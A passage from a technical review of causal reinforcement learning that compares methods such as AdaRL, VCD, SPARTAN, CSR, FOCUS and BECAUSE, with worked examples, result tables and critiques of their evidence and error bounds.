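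Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, point out that DUSDi's penalty does not directly prevent side effects. Suppose a robot knocks over a vase every time it picks up a tool, whichever setting of the skill it uses. The state of the vase then does not depend on the setting, so DUSDi's penalty is zero. Their method instead penalises any change to a variable that the skill is not meant to affect. Its skills reached about three times as many states as the original versions of three skill-learning methods, and did better than DUSDi on two tasks that required avoiding side effects.

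This penalty can also discourage tool use, since driving in a nail moves the hammer. If the penalty compares only the first and last states, the skill can avoid it by putting the hammer back. The designer can also count the hammer as a target. A causal graph could help identify which tools a skill needs, but the method does not learn one.

### What the links add to the list of variables

The most direct comparison comes from Peng and colleagues, who gave every method the same variables and possible subgoals. One method, MEGA, trained skills in advance like CDHRL, but chose which to practise based on its training progress instead of a causal graph. It failed to find a useful hierarchy in either game. In Eden, where the agent has to obtain meat before it can eat, CDHRL learned both skills faster and more reliably than MEGA. This is good evidence that using dependencies helps when one skill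 requires another, though CDHRL also had more levels of policies, which may explain part of its advantage.

The evidence from SkiLD is weaker. Wang and colleagues present CSD as a method that uses the separate variables but not their dependencies, whereas the DUSDi paper groups it with methods whose skills mix the variables together. SkiLD's advantage over CSD may therefore come partly from handling objects separately. The test that removed SkiLD's target graphs doesn't isolate the effect of dependencies either, because the remaining method is close to DIAYN, which also doesn't separate the objects.

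DUSDi would be a better comparison for SkiLD, but neither paper compares the two methods. Both papers use the iGibson robot simulator, but their scores are not comparable because the robot handles a peach in one and operates appliances with a remote control in the other. Hu and colleagues compared DUSDi with ELDEN, which learns local graphs, and DUSDi did better. But ELDEN uses its graphs only for exploration and learns no reusable skills, so this result does not show whether using a graph improves skills.

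One DUSDi experiment isolates the value of knowing some dependencies. In two of the particle tasks, Hu and colleagues gave the high-level policy information about which skill components affected which parts of the reward. The agent then learned much faster than it did with the same skills but without this information. However, they specified these links by hand, and the links connected skills to rewards rather than one object to another.

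## Modelling what changes between environments

The methods described so far assume that the environment's mechanisms stay the same, but an agent may have to work in a building with stiffer hinges or control a robot that carries a heavier load. Researchers expect causal models to help in such cases mainly because of the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, the idea that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few factors of its causal factorisation (*Towards Causal Representation Learning*, 2021).

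Each factor in a causal factorisation is the mechanism of one variable. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) argues that if only a few mechanisms change between environments, a causal model can keep the rest, whereas a non-causal factorisation needs fine-tuning throughout. Environments can also differ only in which states are common, in which case every mechanism stays the same.

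### A cart-pole with different gravity

In the cart-pole task, the state variables are the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle φ and angular velocity ω. The standard simulator updates them over a short time step τ as follows:

x′ = x + τv

φ′ = φ + τω

v′ = v + τ × (the cart's acceleration)

ω′ = ω + τ × (the pole's angular acceleration)

Gravity affects only the accelerations of the cart and the pole. It pulls a tilted pole further over, and the falling pole pushes the cart. When gravity changes, a factored model can therefore keep its predictors for the position and the angle, and needs new data only for the two velocities.

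With the simulator's usual settings and a tilt of 0.1 radians, raising gravity from 9.8 to 20 m/s² changes the pole's next angular velocity by 0.033 radians per second, but the cart's next velocity by only 0.0015 metres per second. A method that looks for changed mechanisms could easily miss the effect on the cart.

Whether the change is sparse also depends on how often the agent observes the system. After two time steps, the altered velocities have also altered the position and the angle, so an agent that observes only every second step would find that all four mechanisms had changed.

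### One change factor per environment

Although gravity alters two mechanisms, a single number describes the change. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, build their model around such numbers. In environment k, the next value of variable i is

s′ᵢ = fᵢ(mᵢ ⊙ s, nᵢ · a, wᵢ ⊙ θₖ, noise)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The masks mᵢ, nᵢ and wᵢ select the state variables, the action and the parts of the change factor θₖ that affect variable i. All environments share the functions and the masks, and only θₖ differs. A link that exists in any environment must therefore be in the masks, though θₖ can switch it off elsewhere. The images and the reward have similar equations, each with its own change factor.

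AdaRL learns the model from several source environments and trains one policy for all of them. The policy receives the state variables and the parts of θₖ that have a path to the reward. In a new environment, AdaRL estimates θₖ from a few samples, keeps everything else fixed, and uses the policy without further training.

If the state is fully observed, AdaRL can also identify which mechanisms change. It pools the data from the environments, treats the environment index k as another variable, and tests whether each variable's next value still depends on k given its parents.

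For cart-pole, Huang and colleagues trained on gravity values of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and tested on 15, inside that range, and 55, outside it. They varied the cart's mass in the same way. The table gives average scores over 30 runs, with 50 samples from the new environment and a fully observed state. The pooled model learns from all the source environments together and has no change factor.

| New environment | Pooled model | AdaRL without masks | AdaRL | Trained in the new environment |
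|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity 15 | 1,099 | 1,941 | 2,218 | 2,486 |
| Gravity 55 | 205 | 440 | 508 | 694 |
| Cart mass 1.0 | 749 | 1,946 | 2,260 | 2,678 |
| Cart mass 5.5 | 371 | 875 | 1,002 | 1,406 |
| Both, inside the range | 365 | 1,157 | 1,428 | 1,984 |
| Both, outside the range | 337 | 596 | 689 | 939 |

In every row, roughly three quarters or more of AdaRL's gain over the pooled model remains when the masks are removed. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having a change factor, and the causal graph adds the rest. The difference the masks make is statistically significant in five of the six rows, and it is larger when data are scarce. On average, the masks raised scores by 23% with 20 samples, 17% with 50 and 14% with 10,000.

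The estimated change factor was close to a linear function of the true gravity, which may explain why AdaRL still worked fairly well at a gravity of 55. Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in new environments, but it is too loose to explain these results. With five source environments and 95% confidence, one of its terms is at least 0.81, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 500 environments.

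### Changes that happen over time

AdaRL's change factor is constant within an environment, so it cannot represent wind that picks up while a robot is walking. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, let the factor follow its own dynamics:

θₜ = g(mask ⊙ θₜ₋₁, noise)

A recurrent network estimates the factor's current value from past states, actions and rewards, and another network predicts its next value. The policy can then adjust to the wind as it changes. The method handles gradual and sudden changes, but for sudden ones it assumes that the agent knows at which time steps they can occur.

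Feng and colleagues prove that, under the usual assumptions, the data determine the links among the state variables, the action and the reward, and which state variables the changes affect. They leave open how many separate change factors there are and how these influence one another. The method learns its masks from an initial set of trajectories and then fixes them, so it cannot represent a link that appears later. Feng and colleagues also say that learning the graph takes a lot of computation, which limits how far the method scales.

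Their agent outperformed earlier methods on a simulated running robot with changing wind, and by a larger margin when wind, gravity and target speed changed together. Removing the factored structure reduced performance more than removing any other component. On a task in which a robot arm inserts a peg, the method's best average return was 18.0, against 12.5 for the next best method. But only the peg's target location changed in this task, so the result provides little evidence about changing dynamics.

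### Learning which mechanisms each environment alters

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2022), in *Variational Causal Dynamics*, introduce a model, VCD, that makes the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis part of its training objective. VCD learns a table R of zeros and ones with a row for each environment and a column for each variable. If Rₖᵢ is 0, environment k uses the shared mechanism for variable i. If it is 1, the environment has its own mechanism for that variable. Training maximises

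E[ fit to the data − λ_G × (number of links) − λ_I × (number of changed mechanisms) ]

An environment gets its own mechanism only if this improves the fit by more than λ_I. In a new environment, VCD keeps the graph and the shared mechanisms. It learns a new row of R and replacements for the mechanisms it marks as changed.

VCD represents a change as a set of altered mechanisms, whereas AdaRL represents it with a few numbers. If gravity changes in a room with 50 falling objects, VCD needs at least 50 new mechanisms, while AdaRL may need only one number. But if a single object behaves in a completely new way, VCD can learn a new network for it, while AdaRL can only change the input to its existing functions.

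Lei and colleagues tested VCD on four simulated particles connected by springs and forces like those between electric charges. They trained it on 2,000 trajectories from the normal environment and 2,000 from each of five altered ones. Then they prevented one particle from moving along one axis, a change that was not in the training data. When VCD received mixtures of the particles' coordinates as input, it identified the one changed variable from a single trajectory.

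The experiment compared VCD with a fine-tuned RSSM, a standard dense model, and with an RSSM whose transition model was trained from scratch. Both RSSMs overfitted when they had only a few trajectories, and VCD predicted much more accurately. But the fine-tuned RSSM was a weak baseline, because it had been trained on all the training environments without labels to distinguish them, and so had learned only their average behaviour. The experiment also measured only prediction, so it does not show whether an agent using VCD would act better.

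### SPARTAN's intervention tokens

SPARTAN, the gated transformer described earlier, works with local graphs. Lei and colleagues give every training environment a learned vector, called an intervention token, to represent what changes there, and add it to the object tokens. The gates determine which objects this vector can influence in the current state. The penalty on paths covers these gates too, so the model learns to open them only where the change affects the dynamics. If the middle of the Pong field has strong friction, for example, the token needs to influence the ball only when the ball is there.

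In a new environment, SPARTAN keeps its weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find the vector that best fits the observed data. In Pong, the vector has only 32 numbers. Lei and colleagues gave the model five trajectories without saying which environment they came from. In environments from training, SPARTAN was often as accurate as it was with the correct token. In both familiar and unseen environments, it had lower errors than a fine-tuned transformer and a model with a global graph.

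Most of the unseen environments were new combinations of familiar parts:

| Simulator | Changes seen in training | Unseen environments |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Curved ball paths, friction, gravity on one side, altered bounces, altered paddle movements | Pairs of changes, such as gravity on one side with altered bounces |
| CREATE | No gravity, balls that go down ladders instead of up, bouncier walls, a disabled cannon | Different numbers of objects, with normal dynamics or a familiar change |

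A few changes in the unseen Pong environments were slightly new, such as a right paddle that moves away from the ball, although only the left one did so in training. None of the unseen CREATE environments had a new kind of dynamics.

The comparison with the transformer also confounds sparsity with the method of adaptation. SPARTAN has sparse gates and adapts only a token vector, while the transformer has dense attention and was fine-tuned. Testing a dense transformer that adapts only its token would show how much the sparsity contributes. The global-graph model did adapt a token, but it was already a weaker predictor before adaptation.

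Lei and colleagues say that their method can fail when the new environment contains completely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports. The space of learned tokens may contain no vector that produces the behaviour, however much data the agent collects, although fine-tuning could eventually learn it. They suggest generating many more altered environments for training, so that the tokens cover more of the possible changes.

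### A changed mechanism or a new variable

Some changes add something that the model has no variable for, such as an enemy that appears only at harder levels of a game. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, introduce CSR, which extends AdaRL to this case. For each new task, CSR does the following:

1. Re-estimate only the change factor, and measure how well the model predicts the next image.
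2. If the error is below the model's final error on the first task, treat the change as one of mechanisms alone and keep the policy.
3. Otherwise, add new latent variables, train the parts of the model that use them, and continue training the policy.
4. Remove variables that the current task does not need.

The best way to decide how many variables to add was a search that rewards improvements in prediction. It is slow because each step requires training a model.

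Yang and colleagues tested CSR on four cart-pole tasks in sequence, with images as input and a maximum score of 500:

| Task | Dreamer | AdaRL | CSR | Steps CSR needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50,000 |
| New gravity and cart mass | 398 | 468 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Friction that varies over time | 312 | 410 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Additional levels of force | 356 | 408 | 500 | 10,000 |

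AdaRL adapted to the second task but not to the third, in which friction varied as the cart moved over differently coloured stretches of track. The model needed a state variable to follow these variations, because a change factor can only represent friction that is constant within each environment. CSR also had the highest average score on five Atari games, although on some its lead over Dreamer was small compared with the variation between runs.

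The test in step 2 can give the wrong answer. A new task may be harder to predict only because it is noisier, and extra variables would not help. A mechanism may also have changed in a way that no value of the change factor can represent. The test can also miss an important new object that covers only a few pixels, because the error is summed over the whole image and might not rise above the threshold.

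### Fine-tuning and domain randomisation

The case for adapting only a small part of a model is mainly statistical. In ordinary linear regression, estimating p parameters from N samples adds about p/N of the noise variance to the average squared error. With 200 samples, that is 0.5% for one parameter and 50% for 100. If the one-parameter model cannot fully represent the change, and this adds a constant error of 10% of the noise variance, the 100-parameter model becomes better after about 990 samples. Fine-tuning should therefore do worse than adapting a small part when data are scarce and the change is of a familiar kind, and better when data are plentiful or the change is new. The VCD and SPARTAN experiments fit the first half of this prediction. Lei and colleagues describe a limitation that matches the second half, but they did not test it.

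Domain randomisation avoids adaptation by training one policy in many randomly altered simulations, in the hope that it will also work in the real environment. It needs no data from the new environment and no causal graph, but the designer has to know what to vary. If the policy's input doesn't identify the current simulation, its actions have to be a compromise, since a heavy cart needs more force than a light one. Designers often give the policy a memory so that it can infer the differences from recent experience, which implicitly serves the same purpose as AdaRL's change factor.

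None of these papers includes a full comparison with domain randomisation. The closest is AdaRL's comparison with a pooled model, which achieved 18% to 44% of the score of an agent trained in the new environment, while AdaRL achieved 71% to 89%. The pooled model's results probably understate what domain randomisation can do, because it was trained on only five values of each altered quantity.

### Are real changes sparse?

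The main argument for the hypothesis concerns how changes arise. In an example from *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), a child places a ball on a track, and a light barrier measures the ball's speed further down. An older child may choose higher starting points, which changes the distribution of positions but not how speed depends on position. Moving the light barrier does the reverse. Changing the distribution of speeds while keeping P(position | speed) the same would require exactly matching changes to the child's choice of starting points and the barrier's position, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

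This argument is convincing when each mechanism has its own physical parts, like the child and the barrier. It is weaker when many mechanisms share a cause, since cold weather, for example, can stiffen every hinge in a building. Such a change may still be simple to describe, which favours AdaRL's change factors over VCD's count of mechanisms.

Recent work still mostly assumes sparsity instead of measuring it. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which deals with social surveys, uses a prior under which any given mechanism is unlikely to change. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes only that each mechanism differs between two environments with a probability below one half. This is a weak form of sparsity. With 20 variables and a probability of 0.4, eight mechanisms would change on average, and an agent would have to relearn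 much of its model. The same paper distinguishes true changes from those that appear in the observed variables, which can differ when there are hidden causes. For example, if the temperature is not observed, a cold day looks like a separate change in every hinge.

Mistakes in the graph can have a similar effect. If a model lacks the link from a lock to a door, the door will seem to work by a different mechanism in a building where the lock is usually shut.

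The learned models also can't show whether changes between environments are sparse, because they are trained to find few changes. VCD's training objective penalises each changed mechanism, and AdaRL's penalises differences between its change factors. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) scores each candidate graph by how many of its mechanisms change between environments. This can help find the right graph if changes really are sparse, but a low count for the chosen graph is partly a result of using that count to choose it.

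The experiments show that agents can exploit sparse changes, but not that such changes are typical, because researchers made most of the changes by altering one or two things in a simulator. The Atari games are a partial exception, because their designers created the modes and difficulty levels, but CSR's scores do not show how many mechanisms differed between them. Lei and colleagues also used recordings of real traffic for SPARTAN. They suggest that it would need only a small update for a country where people drive on the other side of the road, but they tested adaptation only in the simulators.

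## Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recordings, such as driving logs or treatment records, and cannot try actions itself. Spurious correlations are more dangerous here because the policy that produced the recordings made actions correlated with states, and the agent cannot break that correlation by acting differently.

Suppose a driver always brakes when a warning light is on and never otherwise, and each time the car slows by 10 km/h. A linear model that predicts

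change in speed = b × brake + w × light

fits these recordings perfectly whenever b + w = −10. The true values are b = −10 and w = 0. With b = −5 and w = −5, the model predicts that braking without the light has half its real effect. With b = 0 and w = −10, it predicts that the car slows by itself when the light comes on. An agent that plans with this last model and wants to spare its brakes will not use them when it needs them. If it could drive, it would discover the error the first time it tried this.

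### Recorded and unrecorded causes

If the recordings include everything that matters, the driver's habits leave gaps in the data but do not bias them. The frequencies are right for every combination of state and action that occurs, but the data contain no examples of braking without the light.

With hidden confounding, the frequencies in the dataset are misleading. Suppose the road is icy half the time, the recordings do not show whether there is ice, and hard braking works only on a dry road. If the driver brakes hard in 90% of dry situations but only 10% of icy ones, hard braking works in 90% of the recorded cases where the driver uses it. An agent that always braked hard would succeed only 50% of the time, and more recordings of the same driver would not reveal this.

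A recorded proxy for the hidden factor, such as air temperature, can help. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues built three one-step decision problems, including one on pricing, in which the policy that generated the data relied on a biased estimate of a hidden factor. A policy that used a proxy for this factor performed about 65% better than one that ignored it.

### FOCUS

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models*, introduced FOCUS, which learns a global graph from recorded data and then trains a policy inside the resulting model. FOCUS assumes there are no hidden causes. To illustrate the mistakes a dense model can make, they describe one trained on rainy days that predicts a car will slow down whenever its wipers are on.

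FOCUS uses the kernel-based conditional independence test, which can detect dependence of any shape between continuous variables. To test a link, it holds fixed all the other variables at the present step and none at the next step. Fixing the present variables blocks indirect routes, as in CDL's test, but fixing a next-step variable can create a false link. Suppose an alarm sounds if the clock has just struck noon or the door is now open. Among the records in which the alarm sounds, if it was not noon, the door must be open, so the clock appears to affect the door.

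The test gives a p-value for every possible link. FOCUS sorts the p-values, looks for a gap between the small ones and the rest, and keeps the links whose p-values fall below the gap. The gap may not be clear, because p-values for absent links are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so some will be small by chance.

The model has one copy of a neural network per state variable, and the mask sets the inputs that are not that variable's parents to zero. FOCUS uses this model in MOPO, an existing offline method that reduces the predicted reward where the model is uncertain. This penalty encourages the policy to stay near states in the dataset.

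### What the error bounds show

Zhu and colleagues analyse linear models. In the simplest case, y has one true cause x, and the recordings also contain a spurious variable z:

y = βx + noise

z = cx + e

A model can move some of the weight from x to z by predicting (β − λc)x + λz, which equals βx + λe. They state that every value of λ fits the recordings equally well, but this is true only if e is always zero. Otherwise λe adds to the squared error, and with unlimited data the best value of λ is zero, so a dense model would also ignore z. In this linear setting, the danger comes from perfect correlations, small samples and regularisation.

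To choose among the solutions, they add a penalty on squared weights, which favours spreading the weight over both variables. They derive

λ = βc / (β² + c² + 1 + (σₑ²/σₓ²)(1 + 1/β²))

where σₑ² and σₓ² are the variances of e and x. If β and c are both 1, λ is about 1/3 when the correlation is nearly perfect and 1/5 when e varies as much as x. The formula does not depend on the number of samples, whereas the influence of such a penalty normally fades as data accumulate.

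Their main theorem bounds the difference between a policy's value in the model and in reality:

2√2 R√ε / (1 − γ)² + γRS / (2(1 − γ)²) × [n·ε_c + (1 + c)λN]

Here R is the largest reward, γ the discount factor, S the largest value of a state variable, n the number of state variables, and ε_c the largest error that remains when the model uses only the true causes. N is the number of false links, c and λ are now their largest values across all links, and ε limits how far the new policy may differ from the recorded one. Removing false links lowers N and therefore the bound.

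The bound is too loose to predict actual errors. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, two values can differ by at most 100. If S and c are 1 and λ is 1/3, a single false link adds 3,300 to the bound. The first term alone exceeds 100 unless ε is below about 0.00001, which requires the new policy to be almost identical to the recorded one. The theorem also has no term for missing links. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes the true graph is known.

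### FOCUS's results

The main experiment used a toy car that has to steer to a destination. If the car always drives at the same speed, its horizontal velocity determines its vertical speed and so becomes a spurious predictor of its vertical position. FOCUS classified 99.3% of the possible causal links correctly. Accuracy fell to 65% when the independence test also held next-step variables fixed, and to 62% with a test that detects only linear dependence.

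The table shows average returns for FOCUS, for MOPO with its usual dense model, and for LNCM, which learns graphs from interventions. The varied recordings come from many stages of a policy's training.

| Task and recordings | FOCUS | MOPO | LNCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, random actions | 68.1 | −30.3 | 9.9 |
| Car, one fixed policy | −58.9 | −50.1 | −5.4 |
| Car, varied policies | 86.2 | 46.2 | 11.4 |
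| Pendulum, random actions | 23.5 | 8.5 | 13.3 |
| Pendulum, one fixed policy | 24.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Pendulum, varied policies | 49.2 | 43.4 | 16.3 |

FOCUS did best in five of the six rows, though its lead over MOPO in the last row is well within the variation between runs. All three methods failed on the car recordings from one fixed policy, so a causal graph did not help in one of the two cases with the least varied data. Zhu and colleagues attribute this failure to extreme bias in the data.

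The pendulum was the only task they used from MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator. In MuJoCo's other tasks, many small simulation steps pass between observations, so almost every variable affects every other and FOCUS has nothing to mask.

### BECAUSE

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *BECAUSE*, learn a graph over features instead of the given variables. Their model has the bilinear form

T(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M μ(s′)

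where T is the transition probability, φ turns the present state and action into a list of features, and μ does the same for the next state. The matrix M contains a weight for each pair of present and next features. In training, the model predicts each next feature as a weighted sum of present ones, so a zero in M removes an input, as a mask does. The method decides which entries are zero using the same two statistical tests as GRADER, and alternates between learning the features and retesting the links.

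Lin and colleagues consider two kinds of hidden factor. One influences the recorded policy, and the other influences the dynamics and may change after training. They assume that such a change leaves the links in M the same. To remove the policy's influence, they average M over the hidden factors u:

M̄ = E[M(u) π(a | s, u)] / E[π(a | s, u)]

where π is the recorded policy. As written, this formula does not remove the confounding. It gives more weight to the circumstances in which the recorded policy tended to choose the action, and these are already over-represented in the recordings. In the example with ice, the same weighting gives

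(0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

which is the misleading recorded rate. The correct answer, 0.5, requires weighting dry and icy roads by how common they are. If the factors behind the policy and the dynamics are independent of each other, the weights cancel, but then there was no confounding to correct.

BECAUSE also trains a network that gives a high score E(s, a) to unfamiliar combinations of state and action. The planner subtracts this score from the predicted reward, so it avoids actions that the recordings do not cover.

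Lin and colleagues tested 18 tasks: three environments, three qualities of recorded data, and either familiar or changed conditions. These are average success rates in percent:

| Method | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| BECAUSE | 73.3 | 43.0 |
| Without the penalty for unfamiliar actions | 64.4 | 32.4 |
| Without a mask | 57.9 | 33.2 |
| With a mask learned once from all the data | 39.3 | 25.2 |
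| MOPO | 53.4 | 28.1 |

The mask helps only if the method keeps updating it, since a mask learned once did worse than no mask. The updated mask raised success both before and after conditions changed, but it hardly reduced the share of success lost to the change. The full method kept 59% of its success, compared with 57% for the version without a mask.

Only one of the three environments, in which a robot lifts a cube, had a planted spurious correlation. The cube's colour predicted its position in the recordings, but this relationship changed in the test. After this change, BECAUSE succeeded 49% of the time and IFactor 48%, averaged over the three data qualities, with no statistically significant difference at any quality. BECAUSE had a much larger advantage when the number of doors to unlock changed. In a driving task, changing the number of pedestrians reduced BECAUSE's success with expert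 data from 95% to 21%.

These figures, like those for the other methods, average each run's best score. An agent limited to recordings could not choose its best version this way, because scoring versions requires testing them in the environment.

According to the paper's theorem, fewer links in M reduce the reward lost through limited data. The proof adds an error term that grows with the number of states to one that grows with the number of links, then keeps only the smaller term, which cannot bound the sum. Keeping the larger term would remove much of the benefit of a sparse graph in environments with many states.

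### Guiding a diffusion policy

Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGDP*, use a learned graph to adjust a diffusion policy, which is a diffusion model that generates actions. At each denoising step, their method moves the action in the direction

∇ₐ log p(s′, r* | s, do(a))

where r* is the best known reward. A model with masked inputs supplies the probability. The guidance therefore favours actions that the model expects to earn a high reward.

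CausalGDP finds the graph using NOTEARS, a standard algorithm that searches for a graph without cycles by continuous optimisation. A different standard algorithm gave similar scores.

CausalGDP starts from recordings but then interacts with the environment and updates its causal graph, so it is not purely offline. On six maze tasks it averaged 190.0, against 185.7 for Diffusion-QL, a diffusion method without a causal graph. Xiao and colleagues took the Diffusion-QL score from earlier work, in which that method learned only from recordings. CausalGDP's extra experience could explain a difference this small.

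They also tested a graph deliberately corrupted with noise:

| Maze | Learned graph | Corrupted graph | Diffusion-QL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 165.4 | 137.5 | 159.3 |
| Medium | 175.3 | 158.3 | 174.2 |
| Large | 266.2 | 228.3 | 252.9 |

The corrupted graph did worse than no graph in every maze. Xiao and colleagues use a theorem to argue that inaccurate guidance cannot make performance collapse. The theorem limits how much the guidance can change performance, but the limit can be large, and the theorem does not guarantee that the change is an improvement.

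### How much the recorded actions vary

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* reports experiments that varied σ, the probability that each agent took a random action instead of the expert's. Even a small σ can be informative. If there are two possible actions and σ is 0.1, the recorded action differs from the expert's in about 500 of every 10,000 steps.

As σ increased, the learned graphs became more accurate, and prediction errors under very different policies fell by up to a factor of 100. Across 1,240 models, those with better graphs also predicted better, but this correlation disappeared after controlling for σ. A model without a graph did as well as the masked model on the same data. The graph did help when agents saw only part of the state.

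The policy that collected the data also matters for methods that learn their variables from images. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) reports that a model could recover the state of a simulated arm from data that covered its positions evenly, but not from data collected by a goal-directed policy. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) prove that a model can recover each of d hidden state variables separately if 2d + 1 actions change the dynamics in sufficiently different ways. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

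When informative transitions are rare in the dataset, an agent can train on them more often. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) found that selecting samples by the model's uncertainty or error reduced reliance on spurious correlations and raised the reward at evaluation.

### Variables that never vary separately

No sampling method can help if the dataset lacks informative transitions. For example, one car may have a working brake and a light that does nothing, while another has a broken brake and an automatic system that slows the car whenever the light is on. A driver who brakes exactly when the light is on produces the same recordings in both cars. Every statistical method therefore has to give the same answer for both, and any definite answer about whether the brake or the light slows the car is wrong for one of them.

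As with the near-duplicate variables earlier, a conditional test can delete both links, and a penalty on links keeps one of them arbitrarily. A penalty on squared weights splits the effect between the two links.

Recombination does not solve the problem either, although CoDA raised success rates on fixed recordings of Pong. CoDA could replace the lit warning light in a braking episode with an unlit one and leave the car's movement unchanged. The new transition would be correct for the first car but impossible for the second, so CoDA would require prior knowledge that the light has no effect.

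A cautious planner can avoid the question by never braking without the light. This is safer than trusting the model, but it also stops the agent from braking for an obstacle that does not trigger the light. To learn more, the agent needs outside knowledge, recordings from a driver with different habits, or a chance to experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues discuss methods that learn first from recordings and then from experiments. *OnlineWM* (2026) replaces the fixed dataset with new simulations, run where the model predicts badly, and compares the outcomes of different actions from the same state.

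## Dependence on given state variables

Most of the methods described so far receive a list of state variables from a person or a simulator and learn only the links between them. But the causal graph depends on which variables are listed, so the same environment can have few links under one list and every possible link under another.

### One system, two descriptions

Suppose an environment has two variables that follow

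x′ = 0.9x + a

y′ = 0.5y

where a is the action. The variables do not interact, and the agent can control only x. The graph has three links: from x to x′, from a to x′ and from y to y′.

Now describe the same system by the sum u = x + y and the difference v = x − y. These contain the same information, since x = (u + v)/2 and y = (u − v)/2. Substituting gives

u′ = 0.7u + 0.2v + a

v′ = 0.2u + 0.7v + a

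All six possible links are now present, and both variables look controllable. A perfect causal test would produce this graph, which would be correct for u and v.

A dense model can predict equally well from either description, but a causal model loses its advantages in the second because its mask cannot remove any inputs. Suppose y stays between −1 and 1 during training and later reaches 10, while x stays near zero. In the first description, the predictor for x′ never uses y, so the change does not affect it. In the second, u is about 10 and v about −10, so both predictors have to extrapolate.

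The graph over u and v is also less useful for other purposes. CDL can drop y, but it has to keep both u and v. CoDA can exchange values of y between episodes, but it can't exchange u and v separately because they form a single component. If the rate for y changes from 0.5 to 0.8, one mechanism changes in the first description but both change in the second, where u′ becomes 0.85u + 0.05v + a and v′ becomes 0.05u + 0.85v + a. If random noise affects x alone, the same noise enters both u′ and v′, so the product formula no longer holds for them.

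Renaming the state variables or doubling x does not change the causal links. The links can change only when variables are combined, as when turning a camera by 45 degrees mixes the horizontal and vertical coordinates. In MoCoDA's square arena, each part of the action mostly affects only its own coordinate, but with a turned camera, both coordinates would depend on both parts.

### Merged, duplicated and missing variables

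Merging is a milder fault than mixing. If a designer records door A and the clock as one variable, that variable has all the links of both. A mask can't stop the model from using the clock to predict door A, because the two are a single input, and if every variable is merged, the model is dense. The clock also looks controllable, so CDL keeps it. CoDA only loses some valid swaps, because it always moves the door and the clock together.

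Duplicated variables cause worse errors. CDL assumes that no variable affects another within a time step. Wang and colleagues note that this rules out a state with both an arm's joint angles and its hand position, because the angles determine the position. If a state includes both anyway, a conditional test may delete the links from both, as explained earlier. If neither then has a link to a cube, the cube looks uncontrollable, and CDL's abstraction may drop it even though the agent has to lift it. CoDA can also wrongly combine the joint angles from one episode with the hand position from another if its mask misses the connection between them.

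The robot state in CDL's own experiments omits the arm's joint angles, which avoids the main duplication. It does include two gripper angles, which would be near-duplicates if the two fingers always opened together.

A missing variable can create false links. Suppose wind moves both a door and a flag, and the state records the flag but not the wind. The flag's position helps predict the door's movement even when the action and every other recorded variable are held fixed, so CDL's test adds a link from the flag to the door. CDL then keeps the flag in its abstraction as action-relevant. More data of the same kind strengthens the evidence for the false link, and the model mispredicts the door when someone ties the flag down. Kori and Russo note more generally that a common cause missing from both the observations and the learned variables may act as a hidden confounder.

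### Filling gaps with past observations

Past observations can sometimes substitute for a missing variable. For example, two successive images of a ball show its velocity, which a single image does not. Agents therefore often receive a fixed number of recent observations. Ten variables over four time steps give 40 inputs, many of them useless.

*From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (Xu, Maasch and Gan, 2026) determines which recorded variables a state must include, given a known causal graph over those variables, the actions and the rewards. Effects in the graph may take several time steps. A valid state must make earlier history unnecessary for predicting the next state, and must not change which action is best. The paper's criterion requires the state to contain the reward's parents in the graph and the variables needed to predict the next state, including those that act through effects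 within a single time step. The paper proves that its procedure returns a minimal valid state.

In the experiments that tested MOSE, giving a neural network only the minimal state often failed to improve learning and sometimes made it worse. MOSE instead supplies histories of several lengths at once and learns which entries to use. It consistently beat both the minimal state and a single fixed history. A version that always kept the minimal state and let the network add other entries did at least as well as MOSE.

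Redundant inputs can therefore help a policy even though they confuse a test for causal links, so an agent may need one set of variables for learning the graph and another for choosing actions. The procedure can't fix a poor choice of variables, because it selects only from those already recorded and assumes that they have no hidden common causes. It couldn't separate u and v into x and y, or discover the wind.

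### What each method received

The papers are open about their reliance on given variables. Wang (2026), in *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning*, a set of talk slides by CDL's first author, labels the group's work on abstraction, exploration and skills with the words "assume state factors are given". That covers CDL, CBM, ELDEN and SkiLD. Five methods from different groups show the same pattern:

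| Method | Variables it received | Stated assumption or limit |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | Positions of the robot's hand and the objects, gripper angles; in the chemical environments, positions and colours | Low-dimensional states, with images left to future work |
| CoDA | Separate states for each object | A "single, known top-level decomposition" |
| Causal action influence | Separate states for each object, with the important object named | Learning causal variables from high-dimensional data is "open" |
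| FCDL | Separate state variables | Full observability and no hidden common causes |
| SPARTAN | Image features computed separately for each object; in traffic, vehicle paths and map lines | "Relies on pre-disentangled object representations" |

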